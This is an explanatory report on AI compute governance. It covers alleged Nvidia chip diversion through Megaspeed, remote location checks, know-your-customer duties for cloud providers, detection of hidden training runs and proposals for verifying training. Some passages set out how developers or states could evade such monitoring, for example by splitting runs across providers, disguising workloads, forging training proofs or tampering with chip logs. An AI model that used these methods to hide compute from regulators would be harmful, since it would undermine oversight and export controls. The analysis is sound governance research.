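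In late 2024, US inspectors found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, Tom's Hardware reports. This is suspicious because idle AI chips lose value quickly. The servers may have been intended for shipment elsewhere, but they may also have been in storage until a building was ready.

Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the figure was 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia had said its checks found everything where it should be, but this is weak evidence if Nvidia didn't know how many chips to look for.

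Nvidia also had trouble enforcing its own ban. It says it stopped sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Teter testified that he put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list after it refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian facilities. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) dates the halt to October. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, after either date. The chips may have come through intermediaries or from earlier orders. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the no-sell decision, so officials did not learn from Nvidia that a major customer had refused an inspection.

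None of this proves that Megaspeed's chips went to China. Bloomberg's 2025 investigation found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, Thairath Online reports, and Nvidia's internal investigations found no evidence of diversion either. Megaspeed hired a US law firm in November 2026 to count its chips and show that it had obeyed the export rules, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). Later that month, a rack of GB300 chips was reportedly found in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese maker, was looking into the reports, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). If the reports are right, at least one rack of 72 chips reached China, but they don't establish what happened to tens of thousands of others.

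The congressional hearings in the first week of December produced no reliable count of smuggled chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had been unaware of any diversion through Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement to Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress. Teter, interviewed by the House committees the day before the Senate hearing, said he still didn't know of Megaspeed diverting any chips to China.

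The Justice Department went much further on 8 December, when it charged three people with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. It wrote that Megaspeed "also facilitates the diversion of export-controlled technology to China" (quoted in Shalev, 2026, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*). According to Second Order by TKN, the indictment describes an order for 1,000 servers for a customer in China, placed after the server maker had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. These are the most specific public allegations so far, but no court has ruled on them.

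### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely because they measure different things. The lowest estimates count only cases that researchers can document one by one. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the total.

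Criminal smuggling cases have involved from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors in a Florida case, a fake property company helped ship 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder, in March 2026, and one pleaded guilty in October. Separately, the Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI, reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025.

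Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per chip on average, and the GB300s cost about $45,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy roughly 22,000 to 30,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy 56,000 to 74,000. The totals may overlap, so adding them together could count some chips twice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

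Even the lower figures matter for compute thresholds. If 25,000 smuggled chips were as fast as H100s and ended up in one cluster, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months. Such a run would be much harder if smugglers scattered the chips among hundreds of buyers.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let a manufacturer or regulator check where a chip is without visiting it. Each chip would hold a secret key that its owner can't easily extract. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and nobody could have prepared the answer in advance because the number is new each time. The server also measures how long the answer took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

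d ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

Here *d* is the distance between server and chip, *c* is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond), *t* is the measured delay, and *p* is the shortest time the chip needs to sign the number. Dividing by two accounts for the signal's round trip.

Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, not counting the time the chip takes to sign its answer. At the speed of light, the signal could travel at most 1,500 kilometres each way, so the chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A more realistic limit is 1,000 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light. Servers in other places can narrow the area further.

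Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 to 150 kilometres to the possible distance. The method can therefore often distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China if a server is nearby, but it can't identify the building. It is weakest near borders. A chip in the Chinese city of Shenzhen could answer a server in neighbouring Hong Kong almost as fast as a chip in Hong Kong could.

An owner can delay a chip's response to a location check to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer while its cryptographic key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Malaysia that responds in place of a chip in Shanghai. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is a simpler way to avoid the check. The regulator would then have to decide whether an unresponsive chip was smuggled, broken, still in its crate or in a data centre that keeps its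 machines offline for security. Location verification would therefore reduce the number of inspections needed, but someone would still have to visit the chips that don't respond.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. An optional check is of little use against smugglers, who would not install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law, and would require exporters to report chips found in the wrong place. By June 2026 it was one of many bills to strengthen export controls, which Feith (2026) called a "historic package of bills" in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In early December Congress was still considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence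 bill, according to The Washington Sun.

Mandatory location checks would not have flagged 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, because the chips were where their owner would have said they were. Tom's Hardware reports that the telecommunications company Indosat bought them in 32 server racks from Aivres, a US server maker, and that a Chinese AI start-up then rented their computing power.

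## Identifying the customers of cloud computing providers

An official would have needed Indosat's customer records to find out that a Chinese start-up was renting the chips in Indonesia. Every compute provider keeps such records, and several proposals would require providers to check their customers on the government's behalf. Banks already do this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify a client's identity before handling the client's money.

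### From the order to the refusal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a proposal to the US government, adapts know-your-customer rules to AI chips. The scheme covers only customers whose use of computing power exceeds a very high threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. Providers could apply the threshold without looking at customers' work, because they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations.

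Providers would easily notice most orders of this size, because the customer has to reserve thousands of chips in advance and usually negotiates with a sales team. The provider can therefore run the check before the customer uses any chips. For customers who instead buy a little more each month, the provider would keep a running total of their compute, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and the customer rented Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation, the warnings would come at roughly 35 million and 55 million chip-hours. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

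The provider would first collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. It would then identify key staff and "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. For these people, it would record names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number, and check the details against government registers. The customer would also explain in general terms what the computing power is for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublets it to. Afterwards, the provider would watch for changes, for example if a customer ordered chips to run a finished model but then appeared to use them for training.

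The provider would keep most of this information in its own files and report only customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Egan and Heim's examples include companies on US sanctions or export-control lists, companies whose owners or directors have strong ties to a country of concern, and companies with unclear funding. A request for far more compute than today's best models need would also count, so the scheme might reveal an unknown frontier developer.

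A provider would have to refuse large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions, unless they had a licence. The government could also order a provider to cut off a customer who broke the scheme's rules. If safety or cybersecurity standards for developers became law, the provider could ask for confirmation that the customer met them.

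Experience with banks suggests that few companies comply with such duties until regulators enforce them. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. KYC is also expensive in banking, where American firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for compute because the scheme would affect few providers and customers, but this depends on keeping the threshold high.

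### Four roles for compute providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made know-your-customer (KYC) checks part of a wider plan in which cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As securers, providers protect model weights and other secrets with guarded buildings, up-to-date firmware and network controls. If the customer is careful too, this is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but not hackers working for a state. As record keepers, they log who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an incident. They already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

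Verification takes more work. A provider would compare a customer's declarations with the hardware's actual activity, for instance to check a developer's claim that it trained several small models rather than one large one. Before giving a developer access to the chips, the provider could also demand proof that the developer had notified the government of a large training run.

Providers can enforce rules by limiting or ending a customer's access, which is their main advantage over controls on the chips themselves. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that a government can control where an exported chip first goes but has no direct control over where its owner sends it next. A provider can cut off a remote customer at any time. But it can't yet block one particular model, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to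 know which model was running.

### What a provider can see

The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found about the information available to providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly or not at all |
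| Power use, network traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Which chips work together, and on what kind of task | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The kind of task, and the compute actually used | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer is training | Contracts and encryption keep it private |

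Contracts generally forbid providers from looking at a customer's code or data except to keep the system running or when the law requires it. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. The same technology might one day let customers prove what they trained without revealing anything else.

Chip-hours are the hardest of these records to fake, but they cover all of a customer's computing, including experiments, failed attempts and answering users' questions. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model could take two to four times the compute of the training run. A developer who has rented 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The factor may be larger. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI in 2024 implies about ten, although it covers a year's research spending and not the development of a single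 model. A regulator can use billing records to identify customers who might have crossed a training threshold, but not to show that any of them did.

### Telling training from other work

To identify customers who are training AI models, a provider has to distinguish training from other uses of AI chips, chiefly inference (running a finished model). In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results. They stay almost constantly busy, their traffic follows regular patterns, and they exchange little data with the internet. When chips serve a model to the public, their workload rises and falls with user demand.

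Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten types of AI model a computing job involved. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

More recent results are better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. A classifier built from 1,404 recorded runs on nine types of chip identified whether a run was training a model with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of a kind not in its training data.

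The classifier missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers and 20 of them are training models. The classifier would find practically all 20 but would also flag about 30 of the remaining 980, so most of its alarms would be false. This is tolerable if the provider responds to an alarm by phoning the customer, but much less so if it cuts off the customer's service. Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests also used only eight chips at once, whereas frontier training uses tens of thousands.

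A provider might itself want to hide a training run, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that needs only a meter on the whole building's power supply. Training runs in repeated cycles, which make the power draw rise and fall regularly. Their program tracks this pattern even when the length of the cycles drifts. In simulations it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

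Only one of eight disguises worked against the program, and not for long. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. If that held for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, a rental bill of $125 million would grow to between $240 million and $460 million. Nobody has shown that the program works in a real data centre large enough for such a run.

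### Splitting a run across providers

If a developer spreads a 10²⁶ FLOP run equally over five providers, each provider sees only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a fifth of the threshold and too little to trigger even the first of Egan and Heim's warnings. Bank customers did something similar when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. They broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice that became known as structuring.

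Each provider's view of a training run depends on how the developer splits it. If the developer trains at one of the five providers after another, moving the partly trained model each time, it might rent 100,000 H100s from each for just under six days. For this reason, Heim and colleagues would have providers record the speed of a customer's chips as well as the total computation. A cluster that could reach 10²⁶ operations in a month then attracts attention even if the customer leaves after a week. If the developer instead trains at all five providers at once, each sees 20,000 chips in use for 29 days, which is much less conspicuous.

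Splitting training across several places used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer methods, which exchange data less often, have made it significantly more feasible. The paper also finds that split training will be difficult to detect unless providers share information, and that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

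A lower trigger would make split training runs easier to catch. If a run is split across *N* providers, at least one must supply at least 1/*N* of the compute, so a trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch any 10²⁶ FLOP run split across ten or fewer. But 10²⁵ FLOP is only about a year's work for 800 H100s, and many businesses that never train a large model could reach that total by running a chatbot. A running total would also have to cover a limited period, because otherwise every steady customer would eventually reach the trigger.

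Alternatively, providers could pool their records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name. Five entries of 2 × 10²⁵ under the same code would then add up to 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist aim to delay hidden training rather than prevent it entirely. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and would count it as a success if evading detection stretched the job to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

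Their conclusion assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, and that all of them know their customers and report. The first assumption looks weak if a training run is split across providers, since each then has to supply only a fraction of the chips. Megaspeed, which is far smaller than the big American cloud companies, imported 136,000 chips. The system also would not cover providers in countries outside it, and Seferis and Fist think the main difficulty is getting governments to cooperate.

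Pooling also works only if the provider can trace the five accounts to the same customer. A developer could set up five shell companies, and the provider would have to identify the owners of each to connect them. That means checking customers well below the threshold, which brings back part of the cost that pooling was meant to avoid. As a compromise, Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for all cloud customers and the full investigation only for those near the frontier.

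Competition law may be another obstacle, because it can restrict what rival companies tell each other about their customers. US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem, and Egan and Heim recommend similar guidance for compute. Cryptographic methods also let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

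The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the government wants to see. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that monitoring raises serious concerns under the US Constitution's protections of free speech and against unreasonable searches if it requires access to encrypted data or obliges providers to build a way to decrypt it. Collecting billing records requires neither. Pooling the chip-hours and ownership details of a few hundred very large customers seems better than applying a low threshold to every customer, at least while few companies can rent chips on this scale.

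### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside company checks who they are or counts their chip-hours. Egan and Heim would leave room to extend the scheme to such companies, and Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal. But a regulator would have only the company's own records unless it audited the company or installed a meter.

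A cloud provider is not always independent of the developer renting its compute, either. Microsoft has been a close partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google of Anthropic, so these providers would be checking customers whose success they profit from. A regulator would also learn little from an identity check on OpenAI or Anthropic, since it already knows who they are. For these companies, the useful part of the scheme is an outside count of their compute that the regulator can compare with their own reports.

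### The American proposal of 2024

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

The US government first tried to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers in 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for this, mainly to combat hacking. Executive Order 14110 later added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train very large models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however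 small.

According to Heim and colleagues, critics said this broad identity check would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. The proposal also left out American customers. It would have let the government restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but not stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be dangerous.

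The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports, but the identity checks also rested on the 2021 order. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that, under a separate January 2026 rule, applicants for a licence to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and list any intended remote users in China and certain other countries.

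### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, narrowed the rental loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule concerns customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

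Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies such customers with a "significant volume" of computing power. The bureau decides on applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media.

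Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers customers using far too little compute to train a frontier model, which makes sense because the bureau also wants to restrict the running of advanced models.

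The rule adds up computing power only within one data centre, or across several linked to work as one, so a customer could apparently stay below the threshold here too by renting smaller amounts from unconnected operators. The threshold and the method of adding up could still change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Egan and Heim wanted KYC to serve both export controls and AI safety. The new rule mainly serves export controls. A data centre operator has to know whether its customer is Chinese, but the licence requirement does not depend on whether the customer is training a model. An unknown developer from France or Texas could rent 100,000 chips without triggering the requirement.

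## Checking what a training run was

A developer might declare that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no biological data. Even a provider that counts every chip-hour can't confirm this. Such a declaration can misdescribe a training run or leave one out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared runs happened as described, and also rule out undeclared runs in both known and unknown data centres.

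### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a scheme for both problems, and several later proposals build on it. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work, copy that piece to the developer's own storage, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that is always the same for the same data, and nobody can feasibly find other data that match it. The chip would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or send it to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load different weights just before it.

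Inspectors would then pick chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. They would visit the chips or have the servers brought to a neutral site, check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging.

For each hash, the developer must supply a training transcript that explains where the hashed weights came from. The transcript contains the training data in the order the run used it, the run's settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer must supply a transcript even for small runs, because a hash alone doesn't show how big the run was.

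Inspectors repeat only parts of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. They choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. If the transcript has 1,000 such intervals and they repeat ten, they use about 1% of the original compute. If the transcript passes, they learn how much compute the run used, what data went in, and how much of the run was reinforcement learning. They can also test the final weights to find out what the model can do.

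Developers would not willingly hand all this to a regulator, let alone a rival. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted, with no outside connection. The developer first submits only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real transcript into the cluster, which confirms that the hashes match, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they passed.

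### How many chips to check

The formula for finding missing chips also applies here. If 1% of a developer's chips took part in an undeclared run, and each of them holds evidence of it, checking 300 chips at random will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Not every chip in the run will hold evidence, because each chip logs snapshots only occasionally. Shavit assumes one every ten days on average. Over a 30-day run, a given chip has a probability of 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%, of logging at least one, which lowers the overall probability only to 94%.

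Training faster doesn't help the developer avoid detection. Finishing in three days would require ten times as many chips, and although only 26% of them would hold a snapshot, 300 checks would almost certainly find one. Spreading the run over ten months with a tenth of the chips doesn't help much either if inspectors return every month.

The number of checks depends mainly on the run's size relative to the developer's stock of chips. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 60 checks a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP takes 771 checks a year, and catching one the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³, takes 24,300. These figures assume the run reaches at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before the run crosses the limit shows only legal training. A regulator who wants to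 catch runs at the limit has to plan checks around a threshold of half the limit, which doubles the number of checks.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make 232,000 checks a year, which is 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. At the same chip speed, that would double Shavit's estimate to around 460 inspectors, and an agency of that size would still be small.

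### When the assumptions fail

The 95% figure requires a random sample. If inspectors visit only the buildings a developer suggests, and the run took place in another one, they will miss it whether they make 300 checks or 3,000. A smaller bias also lowers the probability of detection, which falls from 95% to 78% if the chips in the undeclared run are half as likely as the others to be sampled.

The chips' logs also have to be accurate. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its logging, as Shavit accepts, but most ways of doing so damage the chip, and inspectors could look for the damage. If they recognise a doctored chip only one time in three, 300 checks give them a 63% chance of finding the run, but the checks are useless if they never recognise one.

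The assumption that the list of chips is complete looks like the weakest one today. A chip that isn't on the list can't be sampled, however large the sample is. Of the 20.2 million chips in that count, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. If the chips in this last group are about as fast as H100s, 3% of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month.

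Even with a complete list of chips, the guarantee would not cover all of them. Many existing chips lack the security features the scheme needs. Some others would have to be exempt from logging, because AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell that work from training.

### Proof of training

An honest re-run usually doesn't reproduce the original exactly, because chips round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary between runs. *Hawkeye* (2026), which deals with this problem on GPUs, points out that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, which leaves some room for forgery.

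Shavit borrowed the idea of repeating segments from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to show who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because the developer knows the true transcript and might pay for a second run to hide the first.

One defence is to make the developer log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, so that it can't later invent a training history that fits the weights. Shavit admits that it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. This gap was modest in 2023 but is larger now that developers rely much more on post-training.

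*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that proves which data went into a run. It fingerprints the data and weights at every update and replays about 1% of the updates during training. By the same sampling formula as before, if 300 updates are false, the replays catch at least one about 95% of the time. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system caught nearly every attempt to slip in enough undeclared data to affect the model. It slowed training by at most 19%, which could add about $24 million to a run whose hardware costs $125 million to rent. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

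This is real progress, but it is a long way from verifying a frontier run. Liu and Sharma measured the slowdown on two GPUs over 100 million tokens. For their largest model, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 80 million times less than 10²⁶. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and assumes the trainer can't copy or alter it. That assumption may be good enough for checking academic papers, which is what they built the system for, but it is a strong one to make about a government. The system also can't detect a second run on other machines.

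Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust because they let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two relevant kinds. One proves that every training update was computed correctly and can combine the proofs into a single certificate for the whole run, but it is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and Llama 3.1-405B is 40,000 times larger.

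The other kind proves only that the finished weights reach a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, so a longer training run takes no more work to certify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a prototype that certifies training outcomes for language models, with benchmarks on synthetic numbers. A regulator with a compute threshold needs a different certificate, because this one doesn't show how much compute produced the weights.

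### Secure hardware

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features that Shavit's scheme needs. It carries a secret key from the factory, starts only with signed firmware, and can issue a signed report on the software it is running. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers' secrets, and they don't protect the chip against an owner who attacks it physically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms, reports that the H100's secure mode did not yet work for jobs that use several GPUs, which include every frontier training run. The review relies on an earlier source, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would remove this limit.

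*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a much stronger check, in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which could sign statements about the AI chip's work. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. To show that the guarantee processor contains no back door, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing its design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The enclosure is harder to trust, since *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing tamper protection may be inadequate when the stakes between countries are high.

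Inspectors could also monitor the data centre's network traffic instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and ask the developer to show the data that produced them. If the developer has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing it. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but would not directly prevent the run.

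The table compares how developed these methods are. In Ansari's April 2026 ratings, "needs R&D" means a method is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | What it could show | Rating in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Built and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The chips are where the owner says, without visible tampering | Deployable now | Yes, inspectors already do this |
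| Weight snapshots logged by chips | Which model a chip was training | Needs R&D | No |
| Re-running parts of the training | A declared run happened as described | Needs R&D | Yes, up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, or only the result, without revealing data | Not rated separately | Prototypes |
| Signed reports from the AI chip | Which software the chip ran | Needs R&D for this use | On sale for cloud security |
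| Enclosure with guarantee processor | How much the chip computed, and on what data | Needs R&D | No |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | Declared work matches what went in and out | Not rated | No |

The rating for re-running is now slightly too pessimistic because Liu and Sharma's system appeared after the ratings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that weight snapshots would take one to five years. New features in the chips themselves would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them, which would be between about 2032 and 2034 if work began now.

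### Training spread over distant sites

Few sites have enough power for the largest training runs, so developers have an ordinary reason to spread a run over several sites. The model INTELLECT-1 was trained with newer methods that exchange data less often, and its sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

By 2025, start-ups had used such methods to pre-train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 1/8,000 of the compute used for Grok 4 and below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. Some runs since then may well have been larger. The studies that Ansari reviewed left it unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. A company that links a few of its own large data centres with fast cables faces a much easier task than volunteers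 on the open internet.

Methods that detect data centres work less well when a training run is spread across several smaller sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 7,000 H100s, which would take more than a year to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Fourteen such sites could together finish it in a month if the training method lost no efficiency over the distance, which is an optimistic assumption today.

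Shavit's scheme is less affected, because it samples chips and doesn't depend on where they are. It still works for a run divided among several data centres if they all use chips that keep logs. If the sites belong to different companies, inspectors have to treat all the companies' chips as one stock and make more checks. They can't check sites in countries outside the scheme. The scheme also doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, which exchange data much more slowly than data-centre chips but become more useful for training as it requires less communication between chips.

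### Why rival states need stronger proof

A national regulator can supplement chip logs by demanding documents, questioning employees and prosecuting a company that lies. When one state checks another, the suspected state controls the police and can order several companies to help hide a run. A country that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it could also fall behind in a technology that both consider vital. Baker and colleagues expect that states may refuse to limit their AI development unless they can verify that others are doing the same.

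States are also more capable opponents than companies. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty will mostly look for software weaknesses, but a government has laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Ansari thinks it implausible that even a government would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a back door added at the design stage or in the factory, which would reach every chip at once. The review concludes that cloud records and customer checks are enough for domestic reporting rules, but that a treaty would need on-chip metering and proof of training, which are among the least mature methods. It also argues that tampering need not be impossible, as long as it leaves traces that inspectors can find.

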